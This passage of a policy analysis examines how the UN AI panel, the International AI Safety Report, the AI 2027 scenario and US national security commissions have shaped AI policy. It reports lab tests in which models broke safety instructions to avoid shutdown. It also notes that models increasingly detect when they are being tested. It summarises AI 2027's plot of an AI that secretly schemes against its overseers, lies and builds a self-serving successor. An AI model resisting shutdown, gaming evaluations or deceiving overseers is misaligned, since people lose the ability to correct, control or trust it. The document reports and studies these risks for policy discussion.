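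Two of these terms limit what the panel can contribute on catastrophic risk. The nationality rule gives the United States and China two members each, even though companies in those countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, so it can say little about an AI arms race and treats biological and chemical misuse that concerns the military as outside its mandate.

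More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the UN's scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence. The Secretary-General recommended 40, whom the General Assembly appointed on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

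*General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United Nations' meeting record, shows how much the governments' reasons differed. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that she also told the Assembly her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing what it described as his links to a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreement.

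### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It released the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York.

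The panel mainly warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It found that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also found that government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share.

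The report covers much more than frontier risks. It discusses sexual deepfakes of children, chatbots that flatter vulnerable users, and the thousands of languages that AI systems serve badly. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Those countries have more reason to read an assessment that includes their concerns, but because the report covers so many subjects, the panel could give each only a few pages.

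### What each design gains and loses

The IPCC is the obvious comparison for both bodies. Its scientists write the long underlying chapters, but governments must approve, line by line, the summary for policymakers, which is the part most officials read. Delegates and authors work through the summary for days, and a sentence stays in only if no government blocks it. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

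| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing experts | They nominate advisers, who do not write the text | They appoint the members, from the Secretary-General's list | They nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects them |
| Final say over the text | The chair | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" | Governments, for the summary |
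| Time to produce a report | About a year | Three months for the preliminary report | Five to seven years for a full cycle |

Line-by-line approval gives governments ownership of the findings. A state that has accepted a sentence about the causes of global warming cannot easily dispute it in treaty negotiations a year later. The process also causes delays and sometimes omissions. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, though the charts stayed in the underlying report.

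The same procedure would probably work badly for frontier AI at the moment. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the actual task length would be three to eight times the published figure after one year, and a seven-year reporting cycle would be too slow to be useful. Any government could also weaken a sentence on loss of control, and the government with the most influence over leading developers has already voted against the panel's appointment.

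The International AI Safety Report gives up government ownership of its findings to gain speed and independence. Its credibility depends heavily on Bengio and the writers he leads. This helps with readers who trust them, but a government that distrusts them has no formal stake in the report that might lead it to accept the findings. The UN panel falls in between, because the 117 governments that voted for it approved its members, which is a much weaker commitment than approving its findings.

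In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility as fragile. Oweke points out that member states set the working procedures of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but the UN resolution left the AI panel's procedures undefined. This allowed the panel to start quickly, but it also means that nobody outside the panel can check whether its members followed their own rules.

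Some researchers wanted a sharper division between science and politics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a small committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council to review the report. The UN's panel instead includes a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, as Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported. Excluding company staff would have made the panel look more independent, but it would have lost people with direct knowledge of how developers build AI systems.

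The Singapore Consensus avoids much of this difficulty by asking experts to agree on less. Singapore's government convened researchers in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to decide which technical problems in AI safety most need work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 text, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) state that the Consensus is not a policy document and argue that research on managing risks is often in the interest of all sides, even when companies and countries compete on capabilities.

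The research priorities are fairly specific and include tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested, and ways to stop people from removing safeguards from openly released models. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area of research, society's ability to withstand AI failures, because attempts to prevent harm have not been enough. Employees of rival American and Chinese companies can sign such a list because it doesn't commit their employers to anything. Funders could use it directly, but a diplomat would still have to work out what to propose.

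### From the reports to the summits

Organisers timed each assessment for a particular meeting. If the assessments strongly influenced governments, the texts governments adopted should reflect the main findings.

The first full International AI Safety Report was presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. It grouped the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and found that experts disagreed greatly about how likely loss of control was. The Paris statement concentrated on access to AI, work, sustainability and international cooperation. It praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not address loss of control. The report and the statement both covered jobs and the environment, but this overlap is not evidence of influence, because the French hosts had chosen the summit's themes well before the report appeared.

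About 60 countries and organisations supported the statement, including France, China and India. The United States and Britain declined. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his speech, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also argued that when large established companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly protect those companies. He objected to regulation itself, so a more rigorous account of the risks would probably not have changed his position.

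A year later the second edition went to the summit in Delhi. Some of its findings were more worrying than those of the first. Models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

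The Delhi declaration mainly concerned wider access to AI and its use for economic and social development. It called for AI to be secure and trustworthy, and relied on voluntary initiatives to make it so. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including China and two countries that had refused to sign in Paris, the United States and Britain. Although the United States endorsed the text, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

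In Geneva, governments had no comparable text to adopt. Under the resolution, the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary, and governments seek "common understandings" only at the second Dialogue. The UN notes that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The panel could therefore inform the discussion in July 2026, but the meeting was not set up to produce an agreement that might show the panel's influence. The closest thing to a record of governments' positions is the February vote on the panel's members.

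Governments expressed the most concern about catastrophic risk at the Bletchley summit, before either assessment existed. Over the next two years, the evidence of risk grew, but the summit texts shifted their focus towards access and development. The most likely reasons for this shift are changes of government and the growing economic importance of AI. The texts might have mentioned safety even less without the reports, but the summits provide little evidence that better assessments lead to stronger agreements.

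### Objections about usefulness and timing

Critics often say that a report without recommendations changes little, and the Paris and Delhi summit declarations seem to support this. Defenders can answer that recommendations would drive away some of the governments whose participation makes the reports valuable, and that others can turn the findings into policy. Both assessments may also change how officials think in ways that the declarations do not show.

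In practice, findings and advice are hard to separate. The UN panel describes the arrival of AI agents as a change that "demands action", and its report lists possible responses, such as reporting serious incidents, to several problems. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, used the report's release to urge leaders to act together without delay. It may be sensible for scientists to describe the danger and a politician to call for a response, but this is unlikely to reassure a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI.

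Other critics object to the timing of the evidence. Some think governments are acting on speculation, while others think proof will come only after the damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel uses the same term and adds that it might be too late to make the decision by the time the evidence exists.

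More frequent reports reduce the delay in publishing evidence, but they don't help with harms that researchers cannot yet observe. A partial solution is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a certain result appears. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if tests show that it gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. Officials then don't have to agree on how likely that result is. But the approach depends on tests that reliably detect the capability, and both assessments warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

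### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The UN panel's credibility depends on its independence from companies as well as from states. A week after the panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secured either. The panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. It does not give the amounts or any conditions attached, and it does not include declarations of the members' interests.

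The panel needed donors partly because the resolution required the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions. These contributions must be public. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish those disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

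Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's judgment. They pointed out that it criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on their evidence. They could not tell why it emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and noted that this matches the research of some of its best-known members. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture, and asked the panel to publish its methods and show where members disagreed. Their request seems reasonable, since the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement and its report presents only a "broad consensus". Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of having one.

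The dispute became more serious on 25 September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Separately, the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) reported that the Omidyar Network had disclosed an investment in Anthropic in 2024.

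A financial tie does not show that a donor changed a finding, and the panel has published conclusions unfavourable to AI companies. Its July report criticised developers' control over safety testing, and its September brief on a security breach by OpenAI's agents found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a donor could also influence which subjects the panel chooses, which is much harder to detect from its publications. The tie also gives officials who already opposed the panel a simple reason to dismiss it, regardless of the quality of its evidence. The General Assembly could require published declarations and pooled funding when it reviews the panel's terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

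## How scenarios and forecasts reach political leaders

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on a website on 3 April 2025, without a government commission or a summit at which to present it. Less than seven weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance told an interviewer that he had read it. Over the following year and a half, the authors moved their expected dates later by years and then earlier again, so the case also offers some evidence on how a forecast gains and loses credibility with officials.

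### How the authors made AI 2027

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported in the week of the release that Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions. They and three co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

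AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One of these trends comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was repeatedly doubling. If each doubling kept taking less time than the last, AI systems could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. In the scenario, this is enough for a "superhuman coder", which can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

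After that point the trends are a poor guide, because AI is speeding up AI research. For each later milestone, AI 2027 first estimates how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortens the estimate to allow for AI's help. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

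This acceleration is the most disputed part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast, published a round-up of early criticism that includes an objection from the software developer Steve Newman. He pointed out that the forecast fits about a hundred years of human research into a year or so, and that a single bottleneck could prevent this. If 5% of the work cannot be sped up, for example, the whole can never go more than 20 times faster. The project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that by then AI would do every research task better than the best humans, so no slow human step would remain. Experiments would still need computing power, and the disagreement is largely about how far choosing experiments better could make up for a shortage of it.

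Trends are even less help in predicting how governments would react. For this, AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. It compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war, and says the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

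### Two endings and a committee vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its latest model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. A staffer drafts a memo of options for the president, from business as usual to nationalising the company, and the president puts off any major decision. Chinese spies then steal the model. By September, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that a newer system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind.

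Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with a 6–4 vote by this committee. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. In 2029 the two countries make peace on terms that their AI systems negotiated to benefit themselves, and the following year an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and outside experts help catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. To preserve the country's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power.

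An official can easily imagine being in this story because it gives dates to plan around and names institutions such as the National Security Council and the Pentagon. It also includes a decision that someone in government has to make, and the outcome would change if two committee members switched sides. A scientific assessment may warn that safeguards are falling behind, but it seldom describes the meeting where an official would have to act on that warning.

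In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that such detail makes a forecast less likely to be right, but that it is valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. *AI 2027* makes the same argument.

### From podcasts to the vice president

The scenario reached a large audience within weeks. According to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people visited the website, and 166,000 watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He and Lifland spoke to Lawfare, which covers national security law, and YouTube hosts went through the text page by page. Team members gave talks at Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. The range of audiences probably mattered more than their total size, because Beck and Lawfare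 reach very different people, and both groups interest a Republican administration. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had already found readers in Washington with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

On 15 May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published a long interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). A few days later Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but had not listened to the episode. It is unclear how Vance came across the paper. An aide or a friend may have sent it to him, and the publicity would have made that more likely, but Vance did not credit any podcast.

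Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance replied. He worried that China might not pause, and that Americans would then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The exchange is good evidence that Vance knew of the paper, since he knew whose it was and had little to gain by pretending to have read it. It is much weaker evidence that the paper affected policy. At the Paris summit that February he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* treats as typical of the administration's view at the time. In May he treated a pause as an open question. That may reflect a small change in his thinking, or only the difference between a prepared speech and a conversation with a sympathetic interviewer. The administration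 did not adopt a pause, and two months later Vance was a guest at the launch of its AI Action Plan, where, Fortune (2025) reported, hosts and guests discussed the AI arms race with China.

Some readers thought Vance's answer showed that the scenario had failed, because he had apparently come away more worried about China than about AI. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, since Washington had treated emerging technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. The text partly supports the first interpretation. In the race ending, China wants a treaty and the United States refuses, so a reader persuaded by the plot might have expected Beijing to be willing to stop. Vance seems to have remembered the race but forgotten that detail, or perhaps he never found it believable. But he and his party were worried about China long before they had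 heard of Kokotajlo, so the scenario can hardly have caused the worry.

Vance did act on AI risk a year later, in April 2026, when he called the heads of leading AI companies and told them they all needed to work together. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, his concern had increased because of a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found flaws in well-defended software. In *AI 2027*, a similar demonstration of hacking ability makes AI a higher priority for the fictional administration. Having read the story may have made the briefing easier for Vance to believe, which would count as conceptual use, but he might have reacted the same way if he hadn't read it.

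### The most likely year and the median

The title of AI 2027 led many people to think its authors were confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely to have arrived, were later. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

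The two figures differ because many things could delay AI and few could make it arrive much sooner. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. The most likely story includes none of them, since each is improbable on its own. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a story made up of the most likely events, AI will therefore usually arrive earlier than in the writers' median forecast. Kokotajlo has said that the group considered pushing the whole plot back by a year when his median changed, but decided that rewriting it would take too long and barely affect the implications.

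The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. The figures up to January 2026 come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones come from its periodic updates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 | Median 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
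| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | A lower chance |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last three rows use different milestones, so they are not directly comparable to the rows above. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

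The forecasts moved later during 2025, partly because their authors corrected their calculations. A critic who found mistakes in their timelines model received a $500 reward. At the end of the year, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75% as more data came in.

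In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported greater confidence in their methods, but events surprised them less than three months later.

### The criticism from Marcus and Krishnan

Forecasts of longer AI timelines in late 2025 drew a political reaction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that people overestimate current AI, had already called the AI 2027 scenario a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around an unsound idea. He thought the White House was guided by popular podcasts, which had promoted the scenario and would not let him reply. He also reported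 that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

The complaint about misleading officials has some force. The AI Futures Project put a year in the scenario's title, and most people who heard the title never saw the footnote about medians. In its January 2026 reply, the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It also said that several newspapers had wrongly presented 2027 as a confident prediction, or had made the change in its forecast look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. In November 2025, the group had added a note to the top of the scenario explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that it did not know when AGI would come.

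Marcus also overstated his case, in the opposite direction, when he wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. A median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier arrival, and part of that probability falls before the term ends in January 2029. An official who stopped preparing because of the revised median would be making the same kind of mistake as one who treated 2027 as certain.

Marcus's claim about national policy is also doubtful. Vance attacked safety regulation in Paris two months before the scenario appeared, so the scenario cannot have caused that part of the administration's position. Marcus also did not identify a decision that officials made because of the text. Krishnan's anger, if the account is fair, is better evidence of influence, since an adviser who feels misled by a date has presumably taken it seriously. But an administration opposed to AI regulation also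 had a reason to discredit a prominent warning. The scenario may have strengthened a belief in Washington that very powerful AI was near, but officials with that belief could as easily have decided to speed up AI development as to slow it down.

### The reversal of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the forecast moved sharply in the other direction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all six of its forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

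Their main evidence was a METR investigation of Anthropic. Two days after the update, Chinese readers could find a detailed account of it in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article about a former OpenAI researcher changing his mind. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. That implies a multiplier for AI's contribution of roughly:

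1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the pace in the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and checked the result with several simpler methods. Most of these gave an arrival date for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

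Outsiders cannot check all of this evidence. As 凤凰网 pointed out, METR labelled the 80% figure a guess, and its public report omits the evidence for the important conclusion that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Other forecasters still found the evidence persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and called for a pause, though many people remained sceptical.

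Over 19 months, an official who followed only the headlines would have heard that superhuman AI was coming in 2027, then that it was not, and then that it probably was. Good forecasters change their estimates when the evidence changes, and these forecasters also published their errors, graded their own predictions and offered bets to critics, which should make researchers trust them more. Politicians may react differently, because anyone who cites a date to defend a policy has to explain why the date moved. A forecast that gave the chance of AGI in each presidential term would have been less memorable, but revisions would have been less embarrassing for anyone who relied on it.

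### Forecast or advocacy

*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation." It does not endorse the slowdown ending as a plan, although it favors the committee's choice there over the alternative. It also aims to start a discussion of how to steer toward a good future, and promises policy recommendations later.

Critics doubted the distinction for different reasons. Marcus described the scenario as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which benefit when investors think AGI is close. Others argued that a thriller about a race with China works as an argument for winning the race, regardless of intent. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety makes deliberate marketing hard to believe, but the objection about China does not depend on his motives. Even if every probability in the text was honestly estimated, a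 plot with the same dates but a different company or rivalry could have left Vance with a different worry.

The 2025 revisions, which put the danger further off, are some evidence that the forecasting was sincere. Forecasters who wanted only to alarm governments would have had little reason to announce such a change. They could have been protecting their long-term reputation, but that also requires them to be accurate.

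By mid-2026 the group was openly both forecasting and recommending policy. In July it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as Kokotajlo's policy recommendation. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The November update combined a forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Doing both is not improper, as doctors also give a prognosis and recommend treatment. But officials who dislike the recommendation now have a reason to distrust the forecast. And if the campaign succeeds, the forecast can't be tested, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

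### Scenario exercises for officials

Some organisations take scenarios directly to officials rather than relying on publicity. After the release of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project offered to run its tabletop exercise for people working on AI policy. Players who must advise a president on whether to shut down a suspect AI system have to deal with missing evidence and a close rival, difficulties that someone reading a scenario can skip over. A game also has no fixed ending, so players can test a treaty or an inspection scheme and see how the other side responds.

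The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, prepares several contrasting AI scenarios for policymakers and also uses tabletop exercises. Officials can look for measures that would be useful in most of the scenarios, such as better monitoring of large data centres, without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Revising one scenario also doesn't discredit the whole set. However, a set of scenarios is hard to summarise in a headline, so it is less likely to reach political leaders who aren't looking for it.

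There is no good public evidence that either organisation's exercises have changed a government decision. Attendance and favourable comments show interest at most, and the players may be as self-selected as those of *Intelligence Rising*. Better evidence would be a measure that officials first worked out in a game and then put into a real plan. In *AI 2027*, for instance, government and company officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. If a ministry adopted such a system after rehearsing it, researchers could compare the exercise records with earlier drafts of its emergency plans.

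## How studies of AI competition shape national security policy

National security studies have influenced American law more clearly than any of the scenarios or scientific assessments described so far. Congress began enacting the proposals of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) before the commission finished its final report. But a government that follows the advice in such studies may intensify the race that other reports warn about.

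### How a study of a race can strengthen it

An American report that China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 could persuade US officials that the United States must win, leading them to restrict chip sales to China and spend more on military AI. Analysts in Beijing might then report that the United States is trying to hold China back, and their government might put more money into its own chips and models. The next American study could cite that spending as proof that the first one was right. This can happen even if every study is accurate and neither government wanted a race. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes its rival feel less safe.

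Studies of competition also have practical advantages over other reports on AI risk. They give officials a simple aim, which is to win, and a reason to act quickly. They often include recommendations written as draft law, and some of their writers later take government jobs in which they can carry them out. Few powerful groups object to the proposals because they tend to involve more spending and more contracts. Congress also passes a defence authorisation act every year, which gives the proposals a regular route into law. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the American cities they studied were far more likely to improve a letter they already sent than to start a new one, and adding a proposal to the annual act is probably easier than passing a separate law for much the same reason.

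### The National Security Commission and its successor

A clause in a defence act created NSCAI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included a former deputy secretary of defense and senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. When the final report came out in March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that China was "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest".

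The commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It proposed a technology council led by the vice president, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and a strategy to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Some of its proposals would have reduced the risks of competition. For example, it advised the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to discuss with competitors how AI might affect a crisis.

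Schmidt and colleagues explained that the commission had drafted legislation and executive orders to help Congress and the president move quickly. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report* that government agencies had lent it civilian and military staff and that congressional staff had worked closely with it. This cooperation helps explain the commission's success but also makes its influence harder to measure, because an agency could have used the commission to propose something it already wanted.

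Several sources give some idea of how much the government adopted:

- By one count, Congress and the executive branch had implemented about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024.
- The defence act for 2022 required the Pentagon to state whether it would implement each NSCAI recommendation that concerned it, and to justify any refusal, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute.
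- With Honor, a group that lobbies alongside veterans in Congress, counted seven NSCAI priorities among the provisions it had helped to get into the same act.
- Senator Michael Bennet stated that his amendments to a 2021 competition bill drew on the commission's recommendations, as Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a critical account of Schmidt's role, reports.

Bennet's statement should be treated as strong evidence in process tracing, although a senator also benefits from crediting an expert commission. Bajraktari later told the Senate that Congress had passed many of the commission's legislative recommendations, which is consistent with a figure of 20%. In that figure, a small change in hiring rules counts as much as the $32 billion target, and some of the measures included might have been adopted anyway.

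In May 2024 the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group adopted a spending goal of $32 billion a year, a figure plainly taken from the commission. The group dropped the commission's schedule and called for reaching that level as soon as possible. Congress had still not provided the money, so the group asked for emergency funds to close the gap with actual spending.

The commission may have had its greatest effect through its members and their colleagues. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment restrictions went further than the commission had proposed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing an investigation by *Wired*, traces much of the preparation to a few people connected with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. One was Jason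 Matheny, CSET's founding director and an NSCAI commissioner. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and used a little-known law to bring in staff. It also reports that he and those staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that the staff pushed for policies Anthropic supported.

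When authors enter government, researchers cannot easily separate a text's influence from its writers'. Matheny might have pursued the same controls without the commission, but his time on it had given him worked-out options and contacts who already agreed with them.

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, days after the commission closed in October 2021, and many of the commission's staff moved there. EPIC, a privacy group that had successfully sued the commission to open its meetings, called SCSP a privatised version of it. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president, expanded the aim from leading in AI to ensuring American "domination". SCSP proposed an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington and several parallel programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. It also asked the National Security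 Council to prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that other states had turned into weapons against the United States. The memo listed international cooperation on AGI security among its defensive measures.

SCSP's memo illustrated China's ambition by citing two Beijing institutes whose stated goal is AGI. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a poor example of a race. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI and thinks that a true AGI would need a body, according to Transformer. An official who read only the memo would probably have assumed that the institute was trying to build the same thing as OpenAI.

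### Three proposals from 2024

In 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the national security risks of advanced AI. The company's action plan, published in March 2024, warned about weapons and loss of control. It proposed a new federal agency to license the training of models that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and limits on publishing the inner workings of powerful models. The plan carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not create the agency or the licences.

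Official sponsorship was not enough to get Gladstone's main proposals adopted. The State Department cannot pass the licensing law Gladstone proposed, which would have imposed costs on some of the country's richest companies. Mark Beall, a Gladstone co-founder who left to start a political fundraising group, seems to have understood the difficulty. He praised the plan but told VentureBeat that "now, the real work begins" and that Congress needed to pass a first law.

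In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that nobody had commissioned. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that whoever built it first could gain a decisive military advantage, and that the US government would eventually run its own AGI project. He wanted AI laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and the country to build far more computing and energy capacity. No law or executive order is known to have come from the essay. It probably spread these ideas further in Washington, but Transformer reports that the ideas of imminent AGI and decisive advantage had already become popular among officials after ChatGPT's release.

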